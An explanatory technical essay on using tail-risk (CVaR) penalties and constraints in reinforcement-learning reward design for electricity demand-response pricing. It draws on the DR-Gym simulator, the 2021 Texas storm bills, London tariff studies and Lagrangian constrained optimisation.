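The weight on customers is zero in every row. Sorting customers at $60 hurts nobody, because the price stays the same for the first group and falls for the second, where 20 more people can afford the product. Sorting them at $80 makes 20 people pay $20 more, while another 20 pay $10 less and 10 buy the product for the first time. Customers as a group lose $150, although most buyers are better off than under the single price.

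A regulator who looked only at how many people gained would approve the $80 scheme, and one who looked only at total consumer surplus would reject it. Neither figure shows that the 20 people who now pay $80 bear the whole loss.

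## How does a penalty on the worst outcomes work?

A tail penalty is subtracted from the reward and grows as the worst outcomes get worse. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 shows why an average alone may not be enough. The average residential bill in Texas was $134 that month, up from $115 a year earlier, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Average Texas electricity prices were higher in February 2021* (2021). But customers of at least one company reported bills as high as $17,000, according to a letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021). A staff memo for the committee's *Hearing on "Power Struggle"* (2021) cites an NBC News report of bills of up to $10,000 for a single week.

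The average rose so little because most Texas households paid a fixed rate. The huge bills went to people on "wholesale indexed" plans, which pass real-time wholesale prices to the customer (House Research Organization, *Prohibiting wholesale indexed products for residential electric customers*, 2021). The EIA reports that these prices stayed at or near $9 per kWh for about 77 hours. A household using 2 kWh an hour would have owed $1,386 for those hours, compared with $23 at DR-Gym's fixed rate.

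One customer of Griddy, a company that sold variable-rate electricity plans, faced a bill of more than $11,000, compared with $34 the year before, as Kelly, Szekely and Hiller (2021) reported in *Texas freeze raises concerns about 'ridiculous' variable rate bills*. Griddy had about 29,000 customers, or 0.4% of the market's nearly 7 million households. Adding $1,000 to each of their bills would have raised the average across all households by only about $4.

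Griddy filed for bankruptcy in March 2021, and the Texas Attorney General later announced a settlement that released former customers from their unpaid balances. Those who had already paid could try to recover their money in bankruptcy court. The ban on selling such plans to households took effect on September 1, 2021 (Grubbs, 2021, *Winter Storm Uri 2021*).

### From value at risk to CVaR

Suppose 18 of a utility's 20 households have bills of $100 and the other two have bills of $400. The mean bill is $130, although no household has a bill of that amount.

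One way to describe the tail is value at risk, the smallest amount for which a given share of the bills are at or below it. Here 90% of the bills are $100 or less, so the value at risk at the 90% level is $100. It would still be $100 if the two high bills were $10,000 each, because value at risk depends only on where the tail begins.

CVaR is the average within the tail. The worst 10% of bills are the two at $400, so the CVaR is $400. If those two bills rose to $10,000, the CVaR would too. The CVaR depends on the share of households in the tail. For the worst 20%, it is $250 because the tail also includes two households with bills of $100. For the worst 100%, it is the mean of all the bills.

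This choice would have mattered in Texas. DR-Gym's experiments use the worst 5%, which would be 350,000 of 7 million households. Griddy's customers could have made up at most about 8% of that group.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula calculates CVaR without first identifying who is in the tail. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, state it for rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest. For bills, the signs are reversed:

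CVaR = the smallest possible value of k + (average excess over k) / α

Here α is the share of outcomes in the tail, and k can be any amount of money. A bill's excess is the amount by which it is above k, or zero if it is below. In the example, α is 0.1:

| k | Average excess over k | Average excess / 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $80 | $800 | $850 |
| $100 | $30 | $300 | $400 |
| $250 | $15 | $150 | $400 |
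| $400 | $0 | $0 | $400 |
| $500 | $0 | $0 | $500 |

Raising k by a dollar adds a dollar to the total but takes a dollar off the excess of every bill above k. The saving is larger than the added dollar if more than 10% of bills are above k, and smaller if fewer than 10% are. The total is therefore lowest when k is at the edge of the worst 10%, which is the value at risk. In this example, exactly 10% of bills are above any k from $100 up to just under $400, so all these values give the same total. Once k is fixed, the formula contains only an ordinary average, which a program can estimate from samples.

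Luo and colleagues note that CVaR is more often preferred to value at risk because it is "coherent", meaning it satisfies certain consistency conditions. One of these is that the combined risk of two things must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose a household has a 4% chance of a $1,000 surcharge in each of two months, independently. The value at risk at the 95% level is $0 for each month but $1,000 for both together, because the chance of at least one surcharge is 7.84%. The CVaR of the worst 5% is $800 for each month and about $1,032 for both together, which is less than the $1,600 sum.

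### A tail of households or a tail of futures

The worst 5% can refer to the worst-off households or to the worst things that might happen. Consider two utilities whose bills average $115:

- **Utility A** charges one household in 20 a bill of $400 every month and the rest $100.
- **Utility B** charges everyone $100 in 19 months out of 20 and everyone $400 in the remaining month.

| Measure | Utility A | Utility B |
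|---|---|---|
| Average bill | $115 | $115 |
| Average bill of the worst-off 5% of households, averaged over months | $400 | $115 |
| Average bill in the worst 5% of months | $115 | $400 |

A penalty on outcomes for the worst-off households favours B, while a penalty on the worst futures favours A. DR-Gym's risk term measures how the worst-off households fare. Training maximises the ordinary average reward over simulated days, so the term gives no extra weight to a day on which everyone's bill is high.

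The effect of the penalty also depends on the length of the billing period. If A's $400 bill went to a different household each month, every household would have paid the same total after 20 months, so the household tail of the 20-month totals would equal the average. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained on one-day episodes, so their penalty applies to the highest daily bills, whether or not the same households have them every day.

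Unlike the Texas plans, DR-Gym has a fixed retail rate, so at any constant credit the households that use the most electricity have the highest bills. A household using 4 kWh an hour, twice the average, pays $14.40 a day without credits, even during a price spike. The simulator reproduces the storm's wholesale prices but not the mechanism that led to five-figure household bills.

### Charging the risk hour by hour

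DR-Gym could calculate the CVaR of the bills at the end of the day and subtract it once. Instead, it keeps a running bill for each household and charges the change in CVaR every hour. If the CVaR goes from $0 to $1, then $3, then $4, the charges are $1, $2 and $1. They add up to the final $4 because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once:

(risk₁ − risk₀) + (risk₂ − risk₁) + … + (final risk − previous risk) = final risk

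The starting risk is zero because all bills start at zero. Without discounting, the hourly penalties therefore add up to a penalty on the final bills, but the program gets feedback every hour instead of only at midnight.

Discounting changes the total penalty because later rises in CVaR count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, for example, a $10 rise counts as $10 in the first hour of the day and $7.94 in the last. In the last hour of a week-long episode, it would count as only $1.87. A policy can therefore receive a smaller penalty for a worse result, because a $12 rise in the last hour of the day counts as $9.52, less than a $10 rise in the first hour.

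For an episode of T hours and a discount factor γ, the total can be rearranged as follows:

Discounted charges = γ^(T−1) × final risk + (1 − γ) × discounted sum of the risk in all earlier hours

At a discount factor of 0.99, the program's total penalty is thus the final risk plus 1% of the running risk in each earlier hour, both discounted. Risk that appears early is penalized more because it counts in more hours. Changing each penalty to γ × new risk − old risk would remove this effect, because the intermediate values would cancel even with discounting, leaving only the final risk multiplied by γ^T.

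Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do not state the discount factor they used for training. At 0.99, the distortion within a one-day episode is at most about a fifth, but it would matter more in the multi-day episodes that DR-Gym also supports. The charge depends on the households' running bills, which are not among the 32 numbers in the state, so the program has to estimate them from the time of day, recent demand and the credits paid so far.

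Some systems instead penalize the tail of each period separately. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (Gelissen and Yuan, 2026) trains an investment policy with a penalty on the CVaR of each period's losses. These penalties do not add up to the CVaR of the total loss. In the earlier surcharge example, the monthly CVaRs add up to $1,600, but the CVaR of the two-month total is only $1,032. Penalizing each month separately is stricter here because it treats both months as bad, even though two surcharges in a row are very unlikely.

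### How the penalty moves the switching point

When households' electricity use is fixed, a credit only moves money from the operator to households. Without a penalty on the worst outcomes, paying the credit raises the reward if consumers have more weight than revenue. The penalty adds another reason to pay the credit. The following derivation ignores the budget, discounting and grid stress.

Suppose the utility pays every household the same credit of c dollars per kWh. Let u be the average household's use and h the average use of the households in the tail. The credit has three effects on the reward, before the overall scaling factor:

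- Revenue per building falls by c × u, which lowers the reward by w_R × c × u.
- Consumer cost per building falls by c × u, which raises the reward by w_C × c × u.
- The CVaR of the bills falls by c × h, which raises the reward by w_risk × c × h.

Adding these up and dividing by c × u shows that the credit raises the reward if

w_R < w_C + w_risk × (h / u)

The next table gives the revenue weight below which credits pay off, using DR-Gym's risk weight of 0.3.

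| Tail households' use relative to the average | w_C = 0 | w_C = 0.3 | w_C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone uses the same) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

With DR-Gym's two money weights swapped (0.5 on revenue and 0.3 on consumer cost) and no penalty, the best policy would pay no credits at fixed demand. With the penalty and a use ratio of 2, the threshold is 0.9, so the best policy pays the full credit. It would do so even with no weight on consumer cost, because the threshold would still be 0.6. In this simple case, the penalty corrects the mistake that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn about.

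The penalty acts as a larger consumer weight. Even if all households use the same amount, a risk weight of 0.3 has the same effect as adding 0.3 to w_C. At a use ratio of 2, it has the same effect as adding 0.6. This raises the threshold, the revenue weight above which the best policy pays no credit, but it doesn't limit any bill. Suppose tail households use 96 kWh a day, with w_C at 0.3 and a use ratio of 2. At a revenue weight of 0.89, the best policy pays the full credit of $0.10 and their bill is $4.80. At 0.91, it pays nothing and their bill is $14.40. The risk weight can also be set wrongly. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the threshold would be 0.4, and the swapped weights would again lead to no credits.

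If only households that accept an offer receive the credit, the threshold also depends on who accepts. Suppose the tail households accept 40% of offers, like DR-Gym's "reluctant" type, while average acceptance is 65%. Their share of the money shrinks, and the threshold for w_C = 0.3 falls from 0.9 to about 0.67. If the tail households never accept, the penalty gives the utility no reason to pay credits.

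The penalty would be much stronger if the utility could choose a separate credit for each household. The worst 5% of 50 households is two and a half households, so taking a dollar off the highest bill lowers the CVaR by 40 cents but the average bill by only 2 cents. The condition for paying that dollar is

w_R < w_C + w_risk / 0.05

For w_C = 0.3, the threshold is 6.3 instead of 0.9. The higher threshold applies until the household's bill falls far enough that other households replace it in the tail. DR-Gym uses a single credit rate for everyone, so the utility can't target individual households this way and has to pay the average household to help the worst-off.

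Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that their trained policy lowered the CVaR of household bills by 18–24% compared with paying no credits. Spending 72–85% of a $100 budget evenly across about 2,400 kWh would take 3.0 to 3.5 cents off the 15-cent rate, a 20–24% discount for everyone. An equal discount, with no special protection for the highest bills, would therefore lower CVaR by about as much as the trained policy did.

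They also tested fixed credits from $0 to $0.10 and found that higher credits always lowered the CVaR but modestly reduced revenue. That follows almost directly from how the simulator calculates bills. The test changed the credit but not the risk weight, and the paper reports no policy trained without the penalty, so the results do not show how much the penalty itself changed what the program learned.

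### Training on the worst episodes

One way to use CVaR is to add a CVaR term to the reward. Another is to train the program to maximize the CVaR of its total reward, so that training aims to improve the worst episodes instead of the average one.

A common approach builds on policy gradients, a family of methods that run many episodes and then adjust the policy to make the actions from good episodes more likely and those from bad episodes less likely. The CVaR version that Luo and colleagues describe works as follows:

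1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and add up the reward in each.
2. Find the cut-off for the worst share, such as the fifth-lowest total out of 100.
3. Discard every episode above the cut-off.
4. For each remaining episode, subtract the cut-off from its total, and make the actions taken in it less likely in proportion to the shortfall.

If the five lowest totals are −10, −8, −7, −6 and −5, the cut-off is −5. These five episodes then have weights of −5, −3, −2, −1 and 0, so the worst one has the most influence. The other 95 episodes have no influence, which makes the method slow to learn.

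In a maze from the same paper, each step subtracts 1 point, and the shortest route to the goal crosses a red square with a random extra reward that averages zero but has a standard deviation of 30. A program that maximises its average score takes the shortest route. The average of the worst 5% of a normal distribution is about 2.06 standard deviations below its mean, so the red square lowers the average of the worst 5% of scores by roughly 62 points. A program that maximises the CVaR for a small tail takes a longer route around the square, which slightly lowers its average score.

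Training can also use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With k fixed, it minimizes the average amount by which the total reward falls short of k. The best action then depends on how much reward the program has collected so far, because a risk that is acceptable when the total is well above k may not be when the total is close to k. Luo and colleagues explain that some methods therefore add a running total to the state.

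DR-Gym uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that maximises the average total reward rather than the reward in the worst episodes. It predicts that risk-aware algorithms would protect consumers better, possibly while reducing revenue. Whether they would protect consumers better depends on whose worst outcomes the algorithm penalises. Without credits, seven hours at a wholesale price of $1 per kWh turn the utility's ordinary daily profit of $168 into a loss of about $476, while households' bills stay the same. The episodes with the lowest total reward are therefore mostly days on which the utility loses money, and a program trained on them would mainly learn to limit those losses. Credits during price spikes would reduce the losses and also lower bills, but the households with the highest bills would get no priority.

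## Does a tail penalty reliably prevent harmful policies?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call DR-Gym's risk term a structural guard, but none of their experiments shows it stopping a harmful policy. A direct test would train a program on weights that favour the utility, once with the penalty and once without it. The paper reports no training run with revenue weighted above consumer cost and none without the penalty.

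### What DR-Gym's experiments measured

The researchers trained a policy for two million simulated hours, or about 80,000 one-day episodes, with a fixed random seed. They compared it with four hand-written rules. One never pays credits and another always offers $0.05 per kWh. A third pays $0.10 whenever the wholesale price is above $0.25, and the fourth does the same but shrinks the credit as the budget runs down. The trained policy had the highest total reward and lowered the CVaR of household bills by 18–24% compared with paying no credits.

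That comparison is a weak test, because an equal discount for everyone, with the same total spending, would have lowered the CVaR by about as much. If consumption stayed the same, a constant credit that used up an average budget of $100 would cut every bill by about 28%. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give no percentage for their constant-credit rule.

The 18–24% range covers normal, moderate and high price volatility. The fixed retail rate already keeps price spikes out of the bills, so this range is not evidence of protection against them.

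The test of constant credits described earlier is in the supplementary material, which may not have been peer reviewed. The researchers chose it because it did not require training a separate policy for each risk weight.

By the earlier calculation, a risk weight of 0.3 should be enough to correct swapped money weights if the households in the tail use twice the average. Training with the original and the swapped weights, each with and without the penalty, could test this. Each of the four combinations would need several random seeds, since one run can succeed or fail by luck.

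### London tariffs and household bills

*Stochastic Mixed-Integer Optimization of Dynamic Electricity Tariffs with Consumer Protection* (Kale, Apte and Gosavi, 2026) offers better evidence on how a tail penalty can fail to track household bills. It uses data from 5,566 London households and a mathematical optimiser instead of reinforcement learning. For each half-hour of the next day, the optimiser picks one of three prices from a 2013 trial (3.90, 11.76 or 67.20 pence per kWh). High evening prices reduce peak demand but raise the bills of people who can't shift their use.

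The optimiser minimises the whole group's expected peak load plus a tail penalty, equal to half the average peak in the worst 10% of 50 demand scenarios, and small penalties for abrupt changes in load and price. Bills appear only in the constraints. In the main version, the average bill in each of four customer segments may rise by at most 3% compared with a flat price.

Kale and colleagues tested the resulting prices on 73 days and simulated the bills of 1,112 households. In the table, the 95th percentile is the increase that only 5% of households exceed, and the CVaR is the average increase among those 5%.

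| Limit on bill increases | Peak reduction | Supplier's revenue | Household bill, 95th percentile | Household bill, CVaR | Households paying over 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37% | +1.20% | +12.22% | +18.58% | 8.2% |
| 3% per segment | 2.29% | −2.26% | +8.61% | +14.76% | 3.5% |
| 3% per segment, plus limits for eight households | 2.28% | −2.56% | +7.05% | +13.61% | 3.0% |
| 2% per segment | 2.10% | −2.63% | +7.84% | +13.97% | 3.2% |
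| 0.5% per segment | 1.38% | −2.50% | +6.45% | +11.79% | 2.4% |

All five versions penalise the worst peaks, but without a limit on bills, about one household in 12 still pays over 10% more. A penalty on peak load does not discourage the worst bills and can raise them, because high evening prices lower the peak.

The 3% limit constrains the segment averages, but a household that uses much of its electricity in the evening can pay far more than its segment's average. In the worst-affected segment, 31% of households pay over 3% more.

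For the third version, Kale and colleagues chose eight households with heavy evening use and limited the increase in each one's bill to 10%, both on average and in the worst scenarios. This lowered the 95th percentile of bill increases from 8.61% to 7.05% and the CVaR from 14.76% to 13.61%, while peak reduction fell by 0.01 percentage points. It also did better on all three measures than a 2% limit on the segment average.

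In these results, removing the 3% limit adds only 0.08 points of peak reduction, while the worst segment's average increase rises from 2.48% to 6.81%. But the objective leaves out profit, because the data contain no wholesale costs. The supplier's revenue is about 3.5 percentage points higher without the limit, so a company that put weight on revenue would have a reason to remove it.

Protecting the eight households more strictly, with a limit of 3% instead of 10%, also eliminated almost all of the peak reduction in pilot runs.

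All of these outcomes are simulated. The households in the trial had volunteered, and the optimiser used each day's actual weather, which a supplier would have to forecast.

### A large enough profit outweighs the penalty

When a penalty for harm is one term in a weighted sum, a large enough gain to the operator from that harm will outweigh it. Suppose a utility, unlike the one in DR-Gym, can pass wholesale prices on to its customers during a storm like the one in Texas. That could add as much as $1,363 to a household's bill, the difference between the $1,386 and the $23 in the earlier example.

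If all households are alike and pay the same extra charge, each dollar adds a dollar to revenue per building, consumer cost per building and the CVaR. With DR-Gym's weights, each dollar changes the reward by 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.5, so the best policy adds no charge. With a revenue weight of 0.7, a consumer weight of 0.3 and the same penalty weight of 0.3, the change is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = +0.1, so the best policy charges the full $1,363 despite the penalty.

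This happens because the penalty rises by the same amount with each dollar of increase, so a penalty too small to deter the first dollar is also too small to deter the last. Squaring the increase penalizes large charges much more heavily. The next table compares the two penalties for the same utility, with the second set to 0.001 times the square of the increase.

| Extra charge per household | Gain before the penalty | Straight-line penalty | Squared penalty |
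|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| $200 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| $400 | 160 | 120 | 160 |
| $1,363 | 545 | 409 | 1,858 |

With the squared penalty, the best charge is $200, where the gain exceeds the penalty by 40. The penalty prevents most of the harm, but the best charge still depends on the weights. If the revenue weight rose from 0.7 to 1.1, the best charge would double to $400. A constraint on the charge would hold at any revenue weight.

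### High bills and hardship

DR-Gym's penalty applies to bills, which matter more directly to households than peak load does. But the households with the highest bills aren't always the ones that struggle most to pay them. A household with a monthly income of $10,000 and a bill of $400 spends 4% of its income on electricity, while one with an income of $1,200 and a bill of $150 spends 12.5%. A penalty on the highest bills would concentrate on the first household.

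The risk term shares the consumer-cost term's flaw of counting a lower bill as an improvement even if the household has switched off its heating.

A better penalty could use each household's bill as a share of its income. It could also penalize the electricity that people went without, as Song and Zhao's reward does. Both changes need information that an operator may not have. The household records that Kale and colleagues used, for example, had no socioeconomic data.

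### Lower bills for two households, higher bills for 18

Even when a tail penalty measures the right thing, it doesn't protect anyone outside the tail. Suppose the utility in the earlier 20-household example changes its prices and every household uses as much electricity as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of each of the 18 households | $100 | $110 |
| Bill of each of the other two | $400 | $340 |
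| Average bill | $130 | $133 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | $400 | $340 |

The CVaR falls by $60 while 18 households pay 10% more. With DR-Gym's weights, the utility's extra $3 per household adds 0.9 to the reward, and the matching $3 rise in consumer cost subtracts 1.5. The lower CVaR adds 18, so the reward rises by 17.4. Without the CVaR penalty, the same change would have lowered the reward by 0.6.

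At these weights, a program that could set each bill freely would lower the two high bills and leave the other 18 alone, which is better than the change in the table. It might make that change if the utility had to recover the $120 it gives up on the two high bills.

The result is worse when revenue has more weight than consumer cost. With the two weights swapped, to 0.5 on revenue and 0.3 on consumer cost, each extra dollar from a household outside the tail adds 0.01 to the reward. If the two high bills cannot fall below $340 because those households use so much electricity, the policy with the highest reward raises the other 18 bills from $100 to $340, and the CVaR stays at $340.

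DR-Gym's single credit rate rules this out, but the problem can arise in systems that set individual prices, such as Song and Zhao's.

Penalizing a wider tail helps with the extreme case. If the reward also had a penalty of 0.3 on the average of the highest half of bills, raising all 18 bills to $340 would lower the reward by 14.4 instead of raising it by 43.2. The added penalty would not prevent the milder change in the table, because the average of the highest half falls there too, from $160 to $156.

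Another option is to penalise the largest increases in bills instead of the largest bills. In the table, the largest 10% of increases average $10, so the penalty is 3 and the reward falls by 3.6. The utility would then leave prices as they were. But this penalty does not help the two households that already pay $400, so a designer has to decide whether to protect people from high bills or from increases.

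### Two and a half households

DR-Gym has 50 households, so the worst 5% is two and a half households, and the risk term depends on only three bills, with the third given half weight. The "reluctant" type makes up 15% of the population, or seven to eight households, so at most about a third of them can be in the tail at once.

The CVaR is exact for the 50 simulated households. It becomes unreliable when a utility applies the policy to a whole city, because 50 households may not include the unusual customers who are most at risk. For example, Griddy's customers were about 0.4% of households in the Texas market, so a random sample of 50 households has an 82% chance of including none of them.

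The simulated population may also be less varied than its size suggests, since the CityLearn data cover only five buildings. If the simulator repeats five load profiles to simulate 50 households, ten households share the profile with the highest use, and the whole tail could consist of copies of one building.

More households would help. In the London study, the worst 5% was about five or six households. DR-Gym can simulate 500 households, which would put 25 in the tail, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that each simulated day then takes 13 seconds instead of 0.3. At those speeds, simulating 80,000 training days would take 12 days instead of less than seven hours. The researchers ran only the hand-written rules at the larger size, with synthetic demand data.

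A 20% tail takes less computation and includes ten of the 50 households, but each gets less protection than a household in a 5% tail. Taking a dollar off the highest bill would lower the CVaR by 10 cents instead of 40.

### Disasters missing from the simulator

A penalty can affect training only through outcomes that occur in training. The price spike in Texas lasted 72 hours. DR-Gym's spike storms have a 15% chance of ending each hour, so only about one in 100,000 would last that long, and training episodes end after one day. Prices within a storm are also usually lower than they were in Texas. If the random multiplier in the printed price formula is in dollars, the price reaches $9 in only about 1% of storm hours.

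Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show the simulated prices for the seven-day test modelled on the Texas storm, but report no results for any policy. They also mention no extra demand for heating. The simulator replays precomputed load profiles, so the test can raise prices without the surge in consumption that a severe freeze would bring.

Even a disaster that is in the simulator may count for little. Suppose that one day in 1,000 adds $1,000 to every household's bill:

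- DR-Gym's training averages over days, so this adds $1 to the average daily CVaR of household bills.
- A penalty on the worst 5% of days would count it as $20.
- A penalty on the worst 0.1% of days would count the full $1,000.

If the simulator includes no disaster days, none of the three penalties can account for them. A final test might not reveal the problem. DR-Gym, for example, compares bills using 50 simulated days, and that many days have a 95% chance of including no disaster.

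One fix is to make bad conditions more common in training. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes a sampler that learns which conditions lead to the worst results and runs more episodes under them. The method then gives those episodes less weight to correct for their higher frequency. In a driving simulation, the car ahead braked hard in 0.2% of its decisions. The sampler produced more turns and emergency stops, so the average training episode was about as bad as the worst 1% of ordinary ones.

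Sampling hazards more often during training works only if the designers can control the training conditions and have included the hazard in the simulator. For example, the sampler can make emergency stops more frequent, but it can't add black ice to a simulator that doesn't model it.

Planning for the worst case has the same limit, because the highest peak in a set of scenarios can still be lower than the highest peak in reality. It can also reduce the average benefit. When Kale and colleagues minimised the highest peak across their demand scenarios, the average peak reduction was 1.37%, compared with 2.29% for the standard version.

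### Learning only from failures

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues suggest testing risk-aware algorithms, including CVaR-PPO, for which they cite a 2015 paper by Tamar and colleagues. The method from that line of work trains only on the worst episodes, and Greenberg and colleagues found in tests that it can fail to learn anything useful.

Their main example is a maze. The program earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The long route avoids the guard. The short route has the better average score, but the long one has the better average over the worst 5% of episodes, the measure the method was meant to maximise.

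In each training step, the method ran 400 episodes and learned only from the 20 worst. The program took the long route in up to half of these episodes, but none of those was among the 20 worst, so the method discarded every example of the behaviour it needed to learn.

In most training steps, the episodes it kept didn't help either, because the program reached neither the guard nor the target in any of them and they all scored −32. When the worst scores are all equal, none is below the cut-off, so every episode has a weight of zero and the policy stops changing.

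Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that escape is very unlikely once many episodes tie for the lowest score. If a quarter of a policy's episodes are tied and each training step uses the worst 5% of 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million steps is less than one in 10 million. Running more episodes per step lowers the chance further, because the worst 5% are then even more likely to all come from the tied quarter.

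DR-Gym's published set-up avoids this problem because it trains on every episode. Training only on the worst days would give the program little or no feedback from ordinary days, when swapped weights do most of their harm.

Greenberg and colleagues' solution is to train on all episodes at first and gradually narrow to the worst 5%. They combined this with the sampler described above and tested each part separately in the maze.

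| Training method | Result in the maze |
|---|---|
| Maximise the average score | Short route |
| Train on the worst 5% from the start | Usually fails to reach the target or the guard |
| Worst 5% from the start, with the sampler | Same blindness to success |
| Narrow the tail gradually, without the sampler | Short route |
| Narrow the tail gradually, with the sampler | Long route |

The program needed both gradual narrowing and the sampler. Narrowing let it learn from successful episodes, but without the sampler it met the guard too rarely to give up the short route. In the driving simulation, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training did worse there than ordinary training, even on CVaR, the measure it optimizes.

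A tail penalty can also make a policy too cautious. In a third test, the program had to rent enough servers to handle sudden peaks in user requests. The policy trained with standard CVaR kept eight servers running at all times. The policy trained with the combined method normally kept five and added more when a peak arrived, which gave a better CVaR with a smaller increase in average cost.

Several 2026 methods try to overcome the blindness without controlling the training conditions. They help a program find the policy that scores best on the worst outcomes, but they don't change whose outcomes count or how the reward measures them.

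*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second training signal based on values at risk (quantiles) averaged over the whole tail. A program can improve its estimates of these values step by step from all episodes, including the good ones.

The experiments used ten random seeds in each of three environments. In a similar maze, standard CVaR training failed again, while the proposed method quickly settled on the safe route. In a lunar-landing game with a random bonus or loss for landing on the right half of the ground, only the proposed method came close to always landing on the left. The quantile part of the method has not been proved to converge to the best policy regardless of its starting point.

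One established way to optimise CVaR tracks the total reward so far but gives the program useful feedback only at the end of an episode. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) present a version that gives feedback at every step, and they prove that their algorithms converge.

In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, Jeong and Hong (2026) also narrow the tail gradually, but for problems in which the only decision is when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option. Their method had the highest average CVaR of the CVaR methods they tested across 24 versions of an option problem. It learns from what the program would have earned by stopping at other times, even in successful episodes. It can calculate those earnings because waiting or stopping does not affect the option's underlying prices. A utility's credits do affect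 demand, so the method would not work in DR-Gym without changes.

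## Are limits and other safeguards more dependable than penalties?

A penalty lowers a policy's reward when it causes harm, but a large enough gain to the operator can outweigh the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises one quantity, such as profit, subject to a limit on another, such as harm to consumers. A policy that breaks the limit doesn't count as a solution, however profitable it is.

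### A weight that adjusts itself

A common way to train such a policy is the Lagrangian method, which keeps the weighted sum but lets the weight change during training:

Reward = profit − multiplier × (harm − limit)

The multiplier usually starts at zero. At regular intervals, the program measures the harm and updates the multiplier, which can never fall below zero:

New multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (harm − limit)

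While harm exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises, so harm lowers the reward more. Once harm drops below the limit, the multiplier falls and training can put more weight on profit. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out that setting the multiplier's step size to zero turns this method into a fixed penalty.

Suppose the company from the pricing example must leave its customers a consumer surplus of at least $1,422. The harm is the shortfall from that amount. The next table shows the results with a step size of 0.0005 if training finds the best price in each round.

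| Round | Multiplier | Price | Consumer surplus | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $60.00 | $800 | $622 |
| 2 | 0.311 | $52.63 | $1,122 | $300 |
| 3 | 0.461 | $48.01 | $1,351 | $71 |
| 4 | 0.496 | $46.79 | $1,416 | $6 |
| 5 | 0.500 | $46.68 | $1,422 | $0 |

The multiplier settles at 0.5, the ratio of weights that led to the same price earlier. Nobody had to know that number in advance. If the company recorded its profit in cents, the multiplier would rise to 50 and the final price would stay the same, whereas with a fixed ratio the price would change.

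### When a fixed penalty finds the same solution

Ramirez and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can replace a limit if the problem is convex, which roughly means that each further improvement in one quantity requires giving up at least as much of the other as the last one did. If the penalty weight equals the final multiplier, the constrained solution is one of the best solutions to the penalised problem. The pricing example is convex in this sense, so a fixed ratio of 0.5 works as well as the limit.

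Their counterexample has one variable, x, between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). The aim is to minimize cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. As x increases, cos(x) falls from 1 to 0 and sin(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the best x is the largest the limit allows. With a limit of 0.5, this is x = π/6 (about 0.52).

A fixed penalty drops the limit and minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x), where c is the penalty weight.

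| x | cos(x) | sin(x) | Sum if c = 0.58 | Sum if c = 1 | Sum if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.52 (constrained solution) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.62 |
| 1.57 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.5 |

The sum is not lowest at the constrained solution for any weight c. If c is below 1, the sum is lowest at x = 1.57, where sin(x) is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is lowest at x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives up more of the objective than necessary. Calculus gives 0.58 as the correct multiplier for this limit, but at that weight the sum is highest at the constrained solution.

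An adjustable multiplier doesn't solve this problem by itself, because with plain updates x swings around the solution or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues damp the updates, so that the penalty responds to the size of the current violation as well as to past ones. With enough damping, the method found the correct x for every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

This gap resembles the submarine's middle treasure, which no weights could select. Stochastic policies fill such gaps in the average outcomes, so the counterexample matters less in reinforcement learning than in other kinds of machine learning. But a fixed weight may still fail to single out the constrained solution. If the company in the rebate example must pay each customer at least $40, no fixed ratio singles out that amount, because the best rebate jumps from $0 to $100 at a ratio of 1.

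A plain multiplier also has trouble with this limit. It rises while the rebate is $0. When it passes 1, the rebate jumps to $100 and the multiplier falls again. Over many rounds, the company pays $100 about 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average is $40 but most rounds break the limit.

### Fixed penalties and multipliers in experiments

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two methods on a classification task with 400 data points, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, both as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

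| Method | Settings that landed on 70% | Best result near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0 of 20 | 75% probability, 74% accuracy |
| Adjustable multiplier | 15 of 20 | 70% probability, 84% accuracy |

The 14 smallest penalty weights left the probability between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The multiplier missed the target only at the five smallest step sizes, where it grew too slowly. In the successful runs it ended near 1.83, between two of the penalty weights tested (1 and 2.15). The experiment shows that the multiplier is easier to tune, but the researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

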